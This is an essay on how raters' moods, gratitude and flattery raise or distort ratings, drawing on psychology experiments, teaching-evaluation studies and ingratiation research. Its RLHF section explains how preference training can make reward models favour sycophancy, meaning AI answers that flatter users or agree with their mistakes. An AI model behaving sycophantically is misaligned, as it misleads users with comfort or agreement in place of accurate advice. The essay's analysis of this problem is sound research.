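# Flattery, mood and feeling in ratings: when a pleased rater's approval tracks quality and when it distorts it

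## What a rating records, and how feelings enter it

A rater is anyone whose judgment is recorded as a score or a choice. Patients rate consultations, managers rate employees, and users and paid annotators rate the answers of AI systems. Their approval depends partly on how they feel. A good feeling can be a fair sign of quality, or even part of it, but it can also raise the score of something no better than the alternatives.

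Suppose two people receive the same message, "You were brave, and you did nothing wrong." One is a woman whose father died a week ago and who wrote that she keeps going over his last days in hospital. The other is a man who asked whether he should apologise to his sister after they quarrelled at dinner. Both feel better and give the message five stars out of five.

The woman's request was an emotional-support task: its aim included her feeling better, or less alone. Her five stars report that she does, and nobody is better placed to know. The man had set an advisory task, whose aim is a true belief or a good decision, whatever the person feels on hearing the answer. Whether he owes his sister an apology depends on what he said to her and what came before it. Suppose he had been cruel. He would have enjoyed hearing that he did nothing wrong just as much, perhaps more, and he would have given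 the same five stars. A score that comes out the same whether the advice is good or bad is no help in telling which it is. (The advice may still be right. He may have behaved perfectly well, and his rating would be worthless as a measure of the advice even then.)

The woman's case is also complicated, because "You did nothing wrong" is a claim that might be false if she had ignored a nurse's warning. Her relief would not make it true, so her rating is a good guide to how well the response comforted her but not to whether the claim is accurate.

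### Approval as evidence and approval as constitutive

When an engineer inspects a bridge and passes it, the approval is fallible evidence that the bridge can carry its load. The approval has no effect on the bridge's strength, and it is about as reliable as the engineer is skilled and careful.

Approval of a joke is different because it is constitutive, meaning that it is part of what makes the joke good. If a joke amuses no one, even people who know the language, catch the reference and are in no particular mood, there seems to be no further fact about the joke that makes it funny. Philosophers call such qualities response-dependent, a term Mark Johnston coined in 1989, because defining them requires mentioning how suitable people respond under suitable conditions.

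The contrast goes back to Plato. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but Socrates thinks the gods love an act because it is pious, while Euthyphro thinks it is pious because they love it. Both views fit the same cases, so examples cannot decide between them. Similarly, if all good items and no others got five stars, that would not show whether the ratings tracked the items' quality or helped to create it.

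The two differ in how much room they leave for error. A careful observer in perfect light can still be wrong about whether a tabletop is square. On the philosopher Crispin Wright's account, a careful observer with normal eyes and good light cannot be wrong about whether a tomato is red, because judgments made in those conditions settle what counts as red. The engineer is like the person looking at the table, because the bridge may fall however good the inspection was.

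How far jokes resemble colours is disputed. The simplest view equates the funny with whatever amuses normal people in standard conditions. Defenders of fitting-attitude theories, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, agree that nobody could explain funniness without mentioning amusement, but they hold that even normal people in standard conditions can laugh at something that doesn't merit it. On their view, calling a joke funny means endorsing the laughter, not just predicting it. They therefore need to say which reasons for laughing bear on the joke. An employee may have an excellent reason to find the boss's story amusing, but that doesn't make the story funnier. Both views therefore discount some laughs, and much depends on the normal conditions, the circumstances in which a response counts towards the quality.

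A rating can also differ from the response behind it, because amusement is a feeling and a form collects a judgment. Wright prefers to build response-dependence on judgments, on the ground that someone without the concept of the funny could not be amused in the relevant way. David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism*, saw a drawback in treating valuing as a kind of belief: if valuing were only believing, nothing in the concept would explain why it is a favourable attitude. The difference between feeling and judgment matters for ratings because a bored annotator can recognise a well-made joke and tick "funny" without feeling amused. If laughter makes jokes good, the tick is only evidence of laughter, and sometimes poor evidence. Similarly, the grieving woman might politely give five stars to a friend's message that did not comfort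 her.

Most things people rate have some qualities that a rater's enjoyment is good evidence of and others that it reveals little about. A diner's five-star rating nearly settles whether the meal was delicious, at least for people like her, but it is little evidence that the kitchen kept the chicken at a safe temperature, though she may feel equally happy about both. Because one number covers both, nobody can separate her judgment of the taste from her judgment of the safety afterwards.

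For AI systems, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) recommends dividing the question put to raters into separable dimensions before collecting ratings, and deciding what the raters' judgment is supposed to contribute on each. Raters may be reproducing the designers' judgments or supplying independent evidence. Coyne adds that they may instead have authority, meaning that a representative group may have some right to settle how a system should behave because of who they are. This is close to constitutive approval but differs from it, because a panel of citizens could have the right to decide how blunt an AI system should be and still choose badly. Coyne also observes that asking raters which answer they prefer isn't necessarily a request for evidence. Even more detailed instructions can leave the raters' role unclear. OpenAI asked the raters for InstructGPT, an early system trained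 on human ratings, to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne doubts that a rater could tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view.

### Where the feeling comes from

Psychologists use "affect" as the general word for feelings, including moods and emotions. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a quality of goodness or badness that a person experiences as a feeling, consciously or not. A mood is mild and lasting and has no definite object, while an emotion is stronger and is about something. *Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010) adds that emotions rise sharply and soon pass, and notes that ordinary speech reflects the distinction, since people say they are angry about something but simply in a bad mood.

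For ratings, the cause of a feeling matters more than its kind. Integral affect is feeling caused by the item being rated, while incidental affect is feeling caused by something else, such as the weather or an earlier task. Västfjäll and colleagues imagine someone walking through a park on a warm day with an ice cream when a charity worker shows them a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old facing starvation. The feelings the photograph causes are integral to the decision about giving. The pleasure of the sun and the ice cream is incidental, but it may still affect the donation.

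A feeling can affect a rating of something that didn't cause it. Schwarz argues that people notice what they feel more readily than where the feeling came from, and that they tend to assume it is about whatever they are attending to. Taking a feeling with one cause as a response to something else is called misattribution. People discount a feeling once another cause comes to mind, even when that cause is the wrong one, so a rater can also dismiss a reaction that the rated item did cause.

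Strong emotions may affect judgments less than moods do, because an angry person usually knows what caused the anger and can set it aside, while someone who is vaguely out of sorts can't identify a cause to discount. Västfjäll and colleagues note, however, that the outlook that comes with a particular emotion, such as fear, may still influence judgments when its cause is plain, and that a fading emotion can leave a diffuse mood whose origin the person no longer recognises. They add that researchers have mostly studied integral and incidental affect separately, so much less is known about what happens when both are present, which is presumably most of the time.

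Schwarz claims only that integral feelings give valid information about a person's own response to a thing, not about its quality. A rater who keeps these feelings and discards all others can therefore still misjudge quality. Flattery, which is praise given to please the person praised, whether or not it is true, works through the item itself. Suppose a student ends an essay by thanking the examiner for an inspiring course. The examiner feels a small pleasure, which is integral because its cause is on the page, but the thanks do not improve the essay's argument. If the mark goes up, that is a distortion, a difference between ratings that matches no difference in the quality being rated. The man who asked about his sister is in the examiner's position, because his relief came entirely from the message and not from the weather.

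### How ratings train AI systems

An inflated essay mark is unfair to the other students in the class. Ratings of AI answers affect more people, because developers use them to train systems that then answer all their users.

The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard version, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. Raters compare two or more of its answers to the same prompt and choose the best one. Developers use these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict approval. The reward model can score any answer, including answers no person has read. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of answer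 that score highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' choices.

This is now one part of a larger process, and for tasks such as mathematics, developers can often replace human judgment with an automatic check. But Anthropic, for example, still uses raters. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the work the company engages people to do.

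When a rater picks one of two answers, the rating records the choice but not the reason for it. Lambert gives an example of two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one recommends practice, sleep and less overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single quick run-through and picking one or two points for the audience to remember. Most raters would probably choose the warm reply, but it is also more specific, so their choice doesn't show whether they preferred its sympathy or its advice. A reward model trained on such choices may learn to reward either.

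Collecting many ratings reduces some of the effect of mood. A rater who is cheerful on Monday and gloomy on Tuesday adds noise that tends to cancel over many choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) distinguishes this noise from a shift that pushes judgments the same way for a long period, which does not cancel even if every rater works alone. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but does not show that the state of annotators has skewed any actual system. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from people who screen harmful content, and there is much less about people who compare ordinary answers.

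A small, consistent bias in ratings matters because collecting more data reinforces it. Suppose two answers are equally good, except that one opens with a compliment, and 55% of raters choose that one. That split could easily be luck among 100 choices, but not among 100,000. A reward model trained on the larger set will consistently score compliments a little higher.

Selection can then amplify a slight preference for compliments among the raters. Suppose one answer in ten opens with a compliment, and for each prompt the developers generate sixteen answers and keep the one with the highest score. If the answers are otherwise equal, a complimentary one wins whenever the sixteen include at least one, which happens about four times in five. The effect should be weaker in practice, because real answers differ in many other ways and developers usually keep the system close to its starting point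 during training.

Reward models can favour sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or praise its user where the facts or the situation do not warrant it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, answers that went along with the mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Picking the top scorer from more candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, because selection strengthens whichever preference is already in the scores. Feeling need not be the only source of that preference. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour the reply that seems more supportive, but also that some raters may share the user's mistake.

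A high score alone doesn't show how much a pleased rater's approval is worth. That depends on what caused the feeling, whether the task is meant to produce it, and whether the rater would still approve after learning the cause. The grieving woman would probably keep her five-star rating if she learned that her friend chose those words to comfort her. The man might well withdraw his if he learned that he would have received the same message however he had treated his sister.

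## Mood as information: when a good mood raises a rating

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested whether mood affects judgment by putting people in a good or bad mood, asking them to judge something unrelated, and reminding some of them what caused the mood. If the reminder changes the judgment, people were probably basing it partly on their mood.

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1983 and drew from them a theory called feelings-as-information. The theory has held up better than the size of the effects they reported.

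### How a mood becomes a judgment

Suppose a manager rates an employee's report just after hearing that her house has sold. On Schwarz's account, she in effect asks herself, "How do I feel about this?" She mistakes her pleasure at the sale for a reaction to the report and gives it a higher rating. She need not do any of this consciously, but discounting her mood does take some awareness. If she remembers the sale, she relies instead on whatever else she knows about the report.

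If she knows little else, she may keep her first impression and adjust it by guesswork, taking off a point because she is in a good mood. According to Schwarz, people who correct this way usually overcorrect, so the employee could end up with a lower rating than if the house had never sold. The opposite of discounting is augmentation, in which people give a feeling extra weight because they have it despite a reason to feel otherwise, as when a diner with a headache still enjoys the meal.

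Schwarz reviews evidence that moods have more influence when people choose for themselves than for others, and when they judge how pleasant an activity will be rather than how useful it is. Time pressure increases the influence of feelings and expertise reduces it. Mood should therefore affect ratings most when a hurried rater judges an unfamiliar subject, and least when the rater is an expert with plenty of time.

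A good mood usually raises a rating, but it can also lower one. Leonard Martin and colleagues found that happy people rated a sad story less favourably than sad people did, presumably because a sad story that leaves the reader cheerful seems to have failed. Västfjäll and colleagues describe another experiment in which people rated funny film clips more highly after a film that had made them feel bad than after one that had made them feel good, because the clips gained from the contrast.

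The main rival explanation in 1983 was mood-congruent recall, in which a happy person more easily remembers happy things. The manager would then rate the report highly because her mood brings the employee's past successes to mind. Both explanations predict a higher rating, but if the rating rests on the feeling itself, it should fall back when she remembers the house sale. Mood-congruent recall predicts that it should stay high, because the successes are still in her mind. If recall is the explanation, asking her to list her reasons would also be a poor safeguard, because her mood would already have selected them.

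Clore's earlier research gave him his own reason to suspect that awareness mattered. It suggested that people come to like whoever is around when they feel good, even if that person didn't cause the feeling. He wondered why, then, people don't all end up "falling in love with the paymaster". One answer is that people know their good feeling on payday comes from being paid.

### The room and the weather

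The first experiment in the 1983 paper *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* involved 61 undergraduates and took place in a room once used for hearing experiments on monkeys. In *Mood as Information*, written twenty years later, Schwarz and Clore describe the room as small, dark and soundproofed, with insulation stapled to the walls.

Schwarz and Clore told the students that the study was about memory for sounds. They told some that earlier participants had complained of feeling depressed and tense in the room, told others that people had felt elated there, and told the rest nothing. The students listened to short piano sequences. Then, to fill a 25-minute wait before the supposed memory test, they wrote in detail about a happy or sad event in their lives and answered questions about how satisfied they were with life as a whole.

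Writing about a sad event brings sad memories to mind as well as causing a sad mood, so the design favoured the recall explanation. Yet students who wrote about a sad event and believed that the room was depressing rated their lives about as highly as students whose mood had not been altered. They had the same sad memories as the other sad students, but they could attribute their mood to the room. Sad students who believed that the room should have cheered them up rated their lives lower still, which is the augmentation effect.

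In the second experiment, an interviewer who claimed to be calling from out of town telephoned 84 students, some on the first two sunny days after a long grey spell and the others on rainy days later that spring. The interviewer began some calls by asking, as an aside, how the weather was, and told other students outright that the study was about weather and mood. Students who heard nothing about the weather reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. When the interviewer mentioned the weather first, the difference disappeared, because students called on rainy days no longer gave lower ratings.

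### Why a pleased rater may not discount

In both experiments, pointing to an outside cause for people's moods changed the ratings of those in bad moods but not of those in good moods. If that holds generally, cheerful raters are harder to correct than gloomy ones, and reminding raters what caused their mood may not work well for correcting scores inflated by a good mood.

Schwarz and Clore first supposed that bad moods call for an explanation. Most people feel mildly good most of the time, so someone who feels bad looks for a reason and readily accepts one from an experimenter. This implied that an unexplained bad mood should distract people from other tasks. Schwarz and three colleagues tested the prediction in 1990 by giving happy and sad people either strong or weak arguments for a position. Contrary to the prediction, the sad participants thought the arguments through and the happy ones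 did not.

Schwarz therefore revised the explanation. A good mood signals that nothing is wrong, so people rely more on habit and general impressions, while a bad mood suggests a problem and makes them attend to details. Happy people are thus less inclined to do the careful thinking needed to work out where a feeling came from. Schwarz also cites a study by Sinclair, which found that a sad mood weakened the halo effect, in which one good impression of a person raises every other judgment about them.

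On this revised account, a good mood could both raise scores and make raters worse at telling strong work from weak. The second effect might well do more damage. If an examiner marks every essay five points too high, the best essay still comes first, but an examiner who skims may not notice which essay is best.

But the evidence that good moods resist discounting is thin. The first experiment divided 61 students among at least six combinations of mood and story about the room, or about ten students in each. With groups that small, an effect can easily appear in one mood and not the other by chance.

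The weather result can also be read another way. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, points out that the students called on sunny days were not unusually happy with their lives. The difference came from low ratings on rainy days. Schwarz and Clore infer that the sunny-day students failed to discount their good mood, but perhaps sunshine never raised their ratings and there was nothing to discount. The experiment cannot distinguish between these readings because it included no days of ordinary weather. If the second reading is right, this famous demonstration that mood affects ratings is evidence only that bad moods lower them.

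### How large the effect is

Yap and colleagues repeated the mood experiments on life satisfaction in nine studies, each with five to ten times as many participants as the original. Lucas (2018), one of the researchers, reviews the results in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*. Most of the effects were not statistically significant, and the combined difference between people in better and worse moods was about 0.15 standard deviations (a Cohen's d of 0.15). The earlier studies averaged 11 people per group and typically reported a d between 1 and 2.5.

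Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a d of 1 means that a randomly chosen person from the happier group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the sadder group about 76% of the time. With a d of 2.5 the figure is 96%, and with a d of 0.15 it is 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. These figures compare a good mood with a bad one, so the gap between a cheerful rater and one in an ordinary mood is presumably smaller.

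Lucas argues that the effects reported in the early studies were implausibly large, even before anyone tried to replicate them. Writing about a happy event can affect a person's judgment of life satisfaction only by changing their mood, which then has to change the judgment. The effect weakens at each step, so the effect on the judgment should be smaller than the effect on mood. In the early studies, the effect on the judgment was at least as large.

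Later studies have not reproduced the weather result either. Simonsohn puts the original difference between sunny and rainy days at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is larger than the difference of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed in it. Feddersen and colleagues matched some 90,000 responses from an Australian household survey to weather records and found an effect close to zero. Lucas and Lawless found no systematic effect in a sample of almost a million Americans.

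Simonsohn considers three differences from the original study that might have made the Australian survey miss a real effect. The first is that Schwarz and Clore picked days when the weather was likely to affect mood especially strongly, whereas the survey covered the whole year. But the low ratings in 1983 came on rainy days that followed other rainy days, which are common, and Lucas and Lawless found no larger effect on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. The second is that people answering a long survey might already have connected their mood with earlier questions. But the students in the original study had been awake for hours before the telephone rang, so they also had many other things to connect their mood with. The third is that a national sample is more varied than a group of students, which can hide an effect. But the Australian ratings varied slightly less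 than the students' ratings did.

Schwarz raised a different objection in an email that Simonsohn reports. He said that the 1983 study was about the misattribution of mood, not weather, and that the surveys did not measure mood at all. This does limit what the surveys can show, because if rain barely alters people's moods, it can't alter their ratings much, however heavily people rely on mood when judging. Simonsohn agrees that the theory may be right. He adds that the original result was surprising partly because it is hard to change moods through the weather.

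Some large studies do find a small effect of sunshine. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier*, describes an analysis by Liu, Zhang and Zhao of repeated interviews with nearly 30,000 people in China, who reported slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days. Sunshine after the interview did not predict their answers, though it might have if some hidden difference between places or seasons explained the result. The review *How weather conditions affect well-being* cites a similar finding from Germany. It also cites the 1983 result without mentioning the failures to repeat it.

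This evidence counts against a large everyday effect, but it doesn't show that mood never matters. Suppose a sunny day lifts people's mood by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of mood raises a rating by 0.2 standard deviations. Sunshine then raises ratings by 0.04 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on the scale Schwarz and Clore used. Detecting a difference that small reliably would take roughly 10,000 people in each group, and the 1983 experiment had about 14. People could therefore use their moods exactly as Schwarz describes with almost no effect on a typical survey answer.

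Direct measurements of mood support the same conclusion. Eid and Diener followed people for three months and found that their moods fluctuated considerably while their life satisfaction stayed much the same. The blog Replication Index argues that experiments that induce a mood before asking a question show that people may use their mood to answer, not that they do so outside the experiment.

Life satisfaction is an unusual thing to rate, though, because people know so much about their own lives. Schwarz's theory predicts that people rely less on mood when they have plenty of other information, so mood might more easily sway someone rating an unfamiliar lecturer, or choosing between two explanations of a tax rule they don't understand. The replications don't rule this out.

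### Chocolate, cookies and the evaluation form

Student evaluations of teaching are closer to ordinary ratings. Students judge someone else's work on a form, and universities use the results in decisions about promotion. In a 2007 paper, which Sex, Drugs and Economics' *A sweet way for teachers to improve* (2022) quotes at length, Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee tested whether chocolate would affect these evaluations. About 100 students on three university courses filled in a nine-question form in the ninth week of teaching. In half of the class sections, Youmans first passed round a bag of small chocolate bars, saying they were left over from another event and he wanted to get rid of them. He stressed that the chocolate was his, so that students would not think it was a gift from their teacher.

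Students whom Youmans and Jee offered chocolate gave an average rating of 4.07 out of 5, and the others gave 3.85. The paper reports an effect of 0.33 standard deviations, although its averages and spreads imply about 0.25. The p-value was .05, the usual threshold for significance. The sections in each course had the same lecturer and teaching assistant, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanations. But the researchers assigned chocolate by section, and there were only a few sections. If one happened to be livelier than its pair, the difference would look like an effect of chocolate.

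In The Daily Northwestern's *Chocolates sweeten up student assessments* (2007), a student admitted that her mood affected how she rated professors but said there was "no way" chocolate would. She may have been right about herself. But if Schwarz is right, raters will often be sincerely mistaken about this, because a mood influences a judgment most when people don't connect the two.

In a stronger test, *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching* (Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues, 2018) randomly allocated 118 medical students to 20 groups for a session on emergency medicine. The same teachers taught every group from the same material, and ten of the groups were given 500 grams of chocolate cookies. The 112 students who returned the form gave the teachers an average of 113.4 points in the cookie groups and 109.2 in the others, an effect size of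 0.68. The total score for the course was about 3% higher in the cookie groups (224.5 against 217.2), an effect size of 0.51.

Students rated the course material 10.1 with cookies and 8.4 without, though the material was identical, which looks like a clear case of distortion. The scores for the whole session are harder to interpret because the cookies were there during the teaching, so students who enjoyed them may have been reporting accurately that the session was pleasant.

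In Supply Side Liberal's *Availability of Cookies During an Academic Course Session Affects Evaluation of Teaching*, the economist Miles Kimball accepts that enjoyment could be a secondary aim of teaching, but he regards the cookie result as a sign that the forms measure even enjoyment of the learning poorly. He gives a smaller average effect, 0.38 standard deviations, and notes that the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, which left them room to choose a favourable one. He calls the evidence suggestive and wants a considerably larger trial. The result also calls for caution because students in the same session share its jokes and delays as well as its cookies, so 112 forms from 20 groups provide less evidence than 112 independent forms would.

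Wood, Kiggins and Kickham (2016), in *Food or Thought*, found that chocolate raised ratings only very slightly, too little to distinguish from chance, while the instructor's perceived political partisanship had a significant effect. In 2018, *Does Distributing Chocolate in Class Boost Instructor Course Ratings* still described the original chocolate effect as unreplicated and the study behind it as having considerable shortcomings.

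Sweets raise ratings by a third or even two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is surprising because direct attempts to change people's moods shift life satisfaction by only about 0.15. Perhaps the sweets studies overestimate the effect, as small studies with striking results often do. Students may also be easier to sway about a course than about their own lives. Or the sweets may work partly through something other than mood, such as gratitude to whoever seems to have provided them, which would make their effect more like that of ingratiation than that of sunny weather.

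### Gratitude and the weight given to advice

Gino and Schweitzer (2008), in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, studied gratitude that was unrelated to the person who benefited from it. In their first experiment, 109 students estimated the weight of three people from photographs. They then watched a film clip of a man receiving an unexpected favour from his coworkers, a man being treated unfairly, or fish on the Great Barrier Reef. After a short writing task, they saw the photographs again, with estimates supposedly from another participant, and gave their final answers.

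Gino and Schweitzer measured how far each student moved towards the other person's estimate. If a student first guesses 150 pounds, sees an estimate of 170 and settles on 161, she has moved 11 of the 20 pounds, so the weight of advice is .55. Students who had watched the favour averaged .55, the fish viewers .27 and the angry students .17. In a second experiment with 107 people, the averages were .52, .26 and .18.

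The grateful students' final estimates were more accurate, but only because the advice was good. The researchers had set each piece of advice within 10 pounds of the true weight, and most people rely too little on other people's estimates. Gino and Schweitzer note that if the advice had been bad and the initial guesses good, gratitude would probably have made the answers worse. Gratitude made people more receptive to advice but no better at judging its quality.

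They suggest that gratitude had this effect because it is a feeling about other people. In earlier experiments by Dunn and Schweitzer, gratitude and anger left over from one situation changed how much people trusted someone else, while pride and guilt, which people feel about their own actions, did not. If so, the kind of good feeling matters as well as its strength. A rater who has just been helped may be more trusting of the next person or system she deals with, but a rater who is merely pleased with herself may not.

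These results warrant more caution than the sample sizes alone would suggest. Across the two experiments, grateful participants gave advice about twice as much weight on average as the neutral group did, and in the first experiment the difference had a d of 1.16. That is as large as the early mood effects that shrank when others repeated the studies. On Many Co-Authors' page *Blinded By Anger Or Feeling The Love*, which reports on the origins of the data, Gino's co-author Schweitzer states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, that he himself never had access to the raw data, and that he does not have the data needed to reproduce the results. This does not show that the findings are wrong, but they are weak support for any claim that depends on the size of the effect.

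### When moods average out

Even if mood strongly affects each rating, it might have little effect on the average. Suppose students in a neutral mood would rate a lecturer 4.0 out of 5, and each student's mood is equally likely to raise or lower the rating by half a point. Each rating is then off by half a point. If the students' moods are independent, these errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by about 0.05 points with 100 students and about 0.005 with 10,000.

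Now suppose that all the students fill in the form just after hearing that the university has cancelled an exam. Every rating rises by half a point, which brings the average to 4.5. Surveying 10,000 students instead of 100 would still give 4.5, and the larger sample would only make the wrong figure look more trustworthy.

In most real cases, raters' moods are partly shared and partly independent. If the good news adds 0.1 to everyone's rating and the rest of their moods are independent, averaging over 100 students is enough to reduce the error from the independent part to 0.05, but no number of students removes the 0.1. Averaging also wouldn't remove the effect of a strain shared by annotators, the kind that concerns Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk.

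A mood shared by one group of raters distorts comparisons with ratings made in a different mood. If the same cheerful students rate two lecturers, both lecturers gain half a point and the gap between them is still correct. If only one lecturer's students heard the news, that lecturer gains half a point over the other for a reason unrelated to teaching. The cookie trial created such a difference in mood deliberately, but a university may create one by accident if it collects its forms on different days.

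Preference data are partly protected from the effects of mood because each rater compares two answers in the same sitting. A mood that makes both answers seem a little better doesn't change which one the rater chooses. This protection fails if a good mood also makes people less careful, as the 1990 experiment on strong and weak arguments suggests it might. Suppose attentive raters choose an accurate answer over a smooth but mistaken one 80% of the time, and cheerful raters do so only 65% of the time. If all the raters are cheerful, collecting more choices will make the estimate of 65% more precise without moving it toward 80%.

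## Flattery, and liking the person who is judged

When a rater compares two answers, the pleasure of a compliment in one of them favours that answer alone, whereas a good mood affects how the rater sees both and largely cancels out. Averaging over many raters doesn't remove the compliment's effect if most of them enjoy praise.

Flattery, or praise given to please, is one form of ingratiation, which is behaviour meant to win another person's liking. Other forms include agreement, favours and self-presentation. Much of the research on ingratiation and ratings concerns work, where applicants and employees have many chances to please the people who judge them.

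### When praise is flattery

Suppose a junior researcher tells the head of his laboratory that her latest paper is the clearest anyone has written on the subject. He knows this is true, but he says it because he wants her to renew his contract.

Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, would call this flattery even though the compliment is true. They compare compliments to assertions, which are supposed to pass on what the speaker knows. The researcher may be an excellent judge of papers, but he would have praised a muddled one just as warmly if it had suited him, so his compliment gives her no reason to believe the paper is clear.

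Suppose sincere colleagues praise 80% of clear papers and 20% of muddled ones, while flatterers praise everything. If the head of a laboratory initially thinks her paper is equally likely to be clear or muddled, praise from a sincere colleague should make her 80% confident that it is clear. Praise from a flatterer should leave her at 50%. If she can't tell which kind of colleague she is asking and thinks the two equally likely, praise should make her only 60% confident, so the presence of flatterers makes sincere praise less informative too.

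Eylon and Heyd go a little too far in treating flattery as worthless evidence. Skilled flatterers choose convincing compliments, and the most convincing are often true. If the researcher praises the paper's clarity but never mentions its originality, the person being flattered may learn something from the omission.

Psychologists also define ingratiation by its motive. Vonk, in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, writes that helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if the helper hopes to borrow the friend's car, and simple helpfulness otherwise. Edward Jones, whose 1964 book shaped the field, thought people usually ingratiate themselves to get something, such as a raise or a good grade. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, define flattery as praise designed to win liking for personal gain, and they too count accurate praise as flattery.

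The flatterer's gain need not be material. Eylon and Heyd describe an obsequious flatterer who wants only attention and appreciation from someone of higher standing, and who may half believe his own compliments. Motives are also often mixed. The researcher may both admire the paper and want the contract, in which case the best test is probably whether he would have said the same about a worse paper.

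Politeness differs from flattery because nobody relies on polite remarks. When a host calls the evening delightful, his guests know he is following a convention. Tact means leaving something unsaid to spare someone embarrassment, whereas flatterers say things they should have left unsaid. Eylon and Heyd also contrast flattery with bribery, because a gold coin keeps its value but a compliment is worth less once the recipient learns why she received it.

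Encouragement is harder to separate from flattery, because people who encourage others do want to please them. Some 1,900 years ago, the Greek essayist Plutarch compared flattery to perfume and a friend's praise to medicine. Both may smell pleasant, but people make perfume only for its smell, while a medicine's smell is incidental to what it does. A friend's praise similarly has a purpose beyond pleasure. His example is a line from the *Iliad* that praises the archer Teucer and urges him to keep shooting as he has been. A teacher who praises a nervous pupil's first paragraph so that she will write a second is encouraging her, and would stop if the praise made her complacent. The praise may still exaggerate how good the paragraph is, even though the teacher's motive is kind.

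Agreement can flatter even when it contains no praise. To test someone who agrees too readily, Plutarch suggests giving him deliberately absurd advice, or making senseless corrections to his writing, and seeing whether he accepts them. He also suggests asking whether the person praises others for the same conduct, and whether he praises them in their absence. These tests depend on finding occasions when a sincere person would say something different from a flatterer, so they require more than one observation. A rater who sees only one answer from an AI system can't run them.

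Some flattery is also hard to spot because it takes the form of actions rather than praise. According to Plutarch, King Mithridates thought of himself as a physician, and some of his companions let him operate on them. He took their confidence as proof of his skill.

### From praise to a higher rating

Flattery can raise a rating in three steps. The rater believes the praise or at least enjoys it, comes to like the person who gave it, and then judges that person's work more favourably.

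Plutarch attributed the first step to self-love. He thought everyone is already their own greatest flatterer, so an outsider only has to confirm what they want to believe. Rogers and colleagues similarly argue that most people think well of themselves, so they find a compliment plausible and have little reason to ask why they are hearing it. Eylon and Heyd add that susceptibility to flattery comes partly from a good trait. Honest praise from a competent person is worth having, and someone who distrusted all praise to guard against flatterers would also learn nothing from their friends' praise.

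People also tend to like those who think well of them. The flatterer gets what he wanted and the other person feels appreciated, so neither has much reason to look closely at what is happening. Jones called this an "autistic conspiracy". Vonk notes that many people ingratiate themselves without realising it, so the flatterer may believe that the two simply get on well.

The best evidence for the last step comes from Wayne and Liden's *Effects of Impression Management on Performance Ratings* (1995), which studied employees and supervisors who had recently begun working together. Six weeks in, Wayne and Liden measured how the employees tried to manage the impression they made, how much the supervisors liked them and how similar to themselves the supervisors thought they were. They collected performance ratings after six months. The results supported a model in which employees' efforts to make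 a good impression raise their ratings by making supervisors like them more and see them as more similar. Because they measured liking before performance, the ratings are less likely to have caused the liking, but the employees whom supervisors liked may also have been better at their jobs.

Flattery can also raise ratings when the rater doesn't much like the flatterer. Rogers and colleagues note that a compliment can make the recipient feel indebted and treat the flatterer favourably in return. They also cite research by Vonk in which flatterers gained credibility. A rater who has just read that their question was perceptive may therefore find the next paragraph of the answer more convincing than it deserves.

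But a rater can like someone more without rating their work more highly. Entrepreneur, a business magazine, describes a study of interns whose supervisors rated both their likability and their performance. Interns who ingratiated themselves skilfully were more popular but got no better performance ratings, while those who did it clumsily were less popular and got worse ratings. Flattery can also improve some judgments of a person while worsening others. In *To flatter the jury*, an experiment with mock jurors, a defence lawyer seemed more likeable, trustworthy and credible, but less confident, when the closing argument flattered the jury more.

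### How much ingratiation raises ratings

In the meta-analysis *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly larger one on liking. We would expect this pattern if ingratiation improves ratings by making the rater like the person more.

The career guide *Political Skills which Increase Income* lists Gordon's results from 69 studies by tactic. Flattery had the largest average effect, at 0.31 standard deviations, followed by agreement at 0.23, self-presentation at 0.15 and favours at 0.05. With an effect of 0.31, a flattered person would give a higher rating than an unflattered one about 59% of the time. Within self-presentation, modesty had an effect of 0.77 and apologising for poor performance 0.59, but self-promotion had a slightly negative effect, at −0.17.

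Flattery was the best tactic with superiors, equals and subordinates, and by the widest margin with superiors. Eylon and Heyd argue that bosses and teachers can't normally flatter the people below them, because a flatterer has to be the weaker party. But a manager might well praise her team just before they fill in a survey about her, where they have the power even though they are her subordinates.

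Ingratiation also worked less well when its purpose was obvious, though it usually still had some effect. An employee has the most reason to flatter the boss just before a promotion decision, which is also when the boss has the most reason to suspect it.

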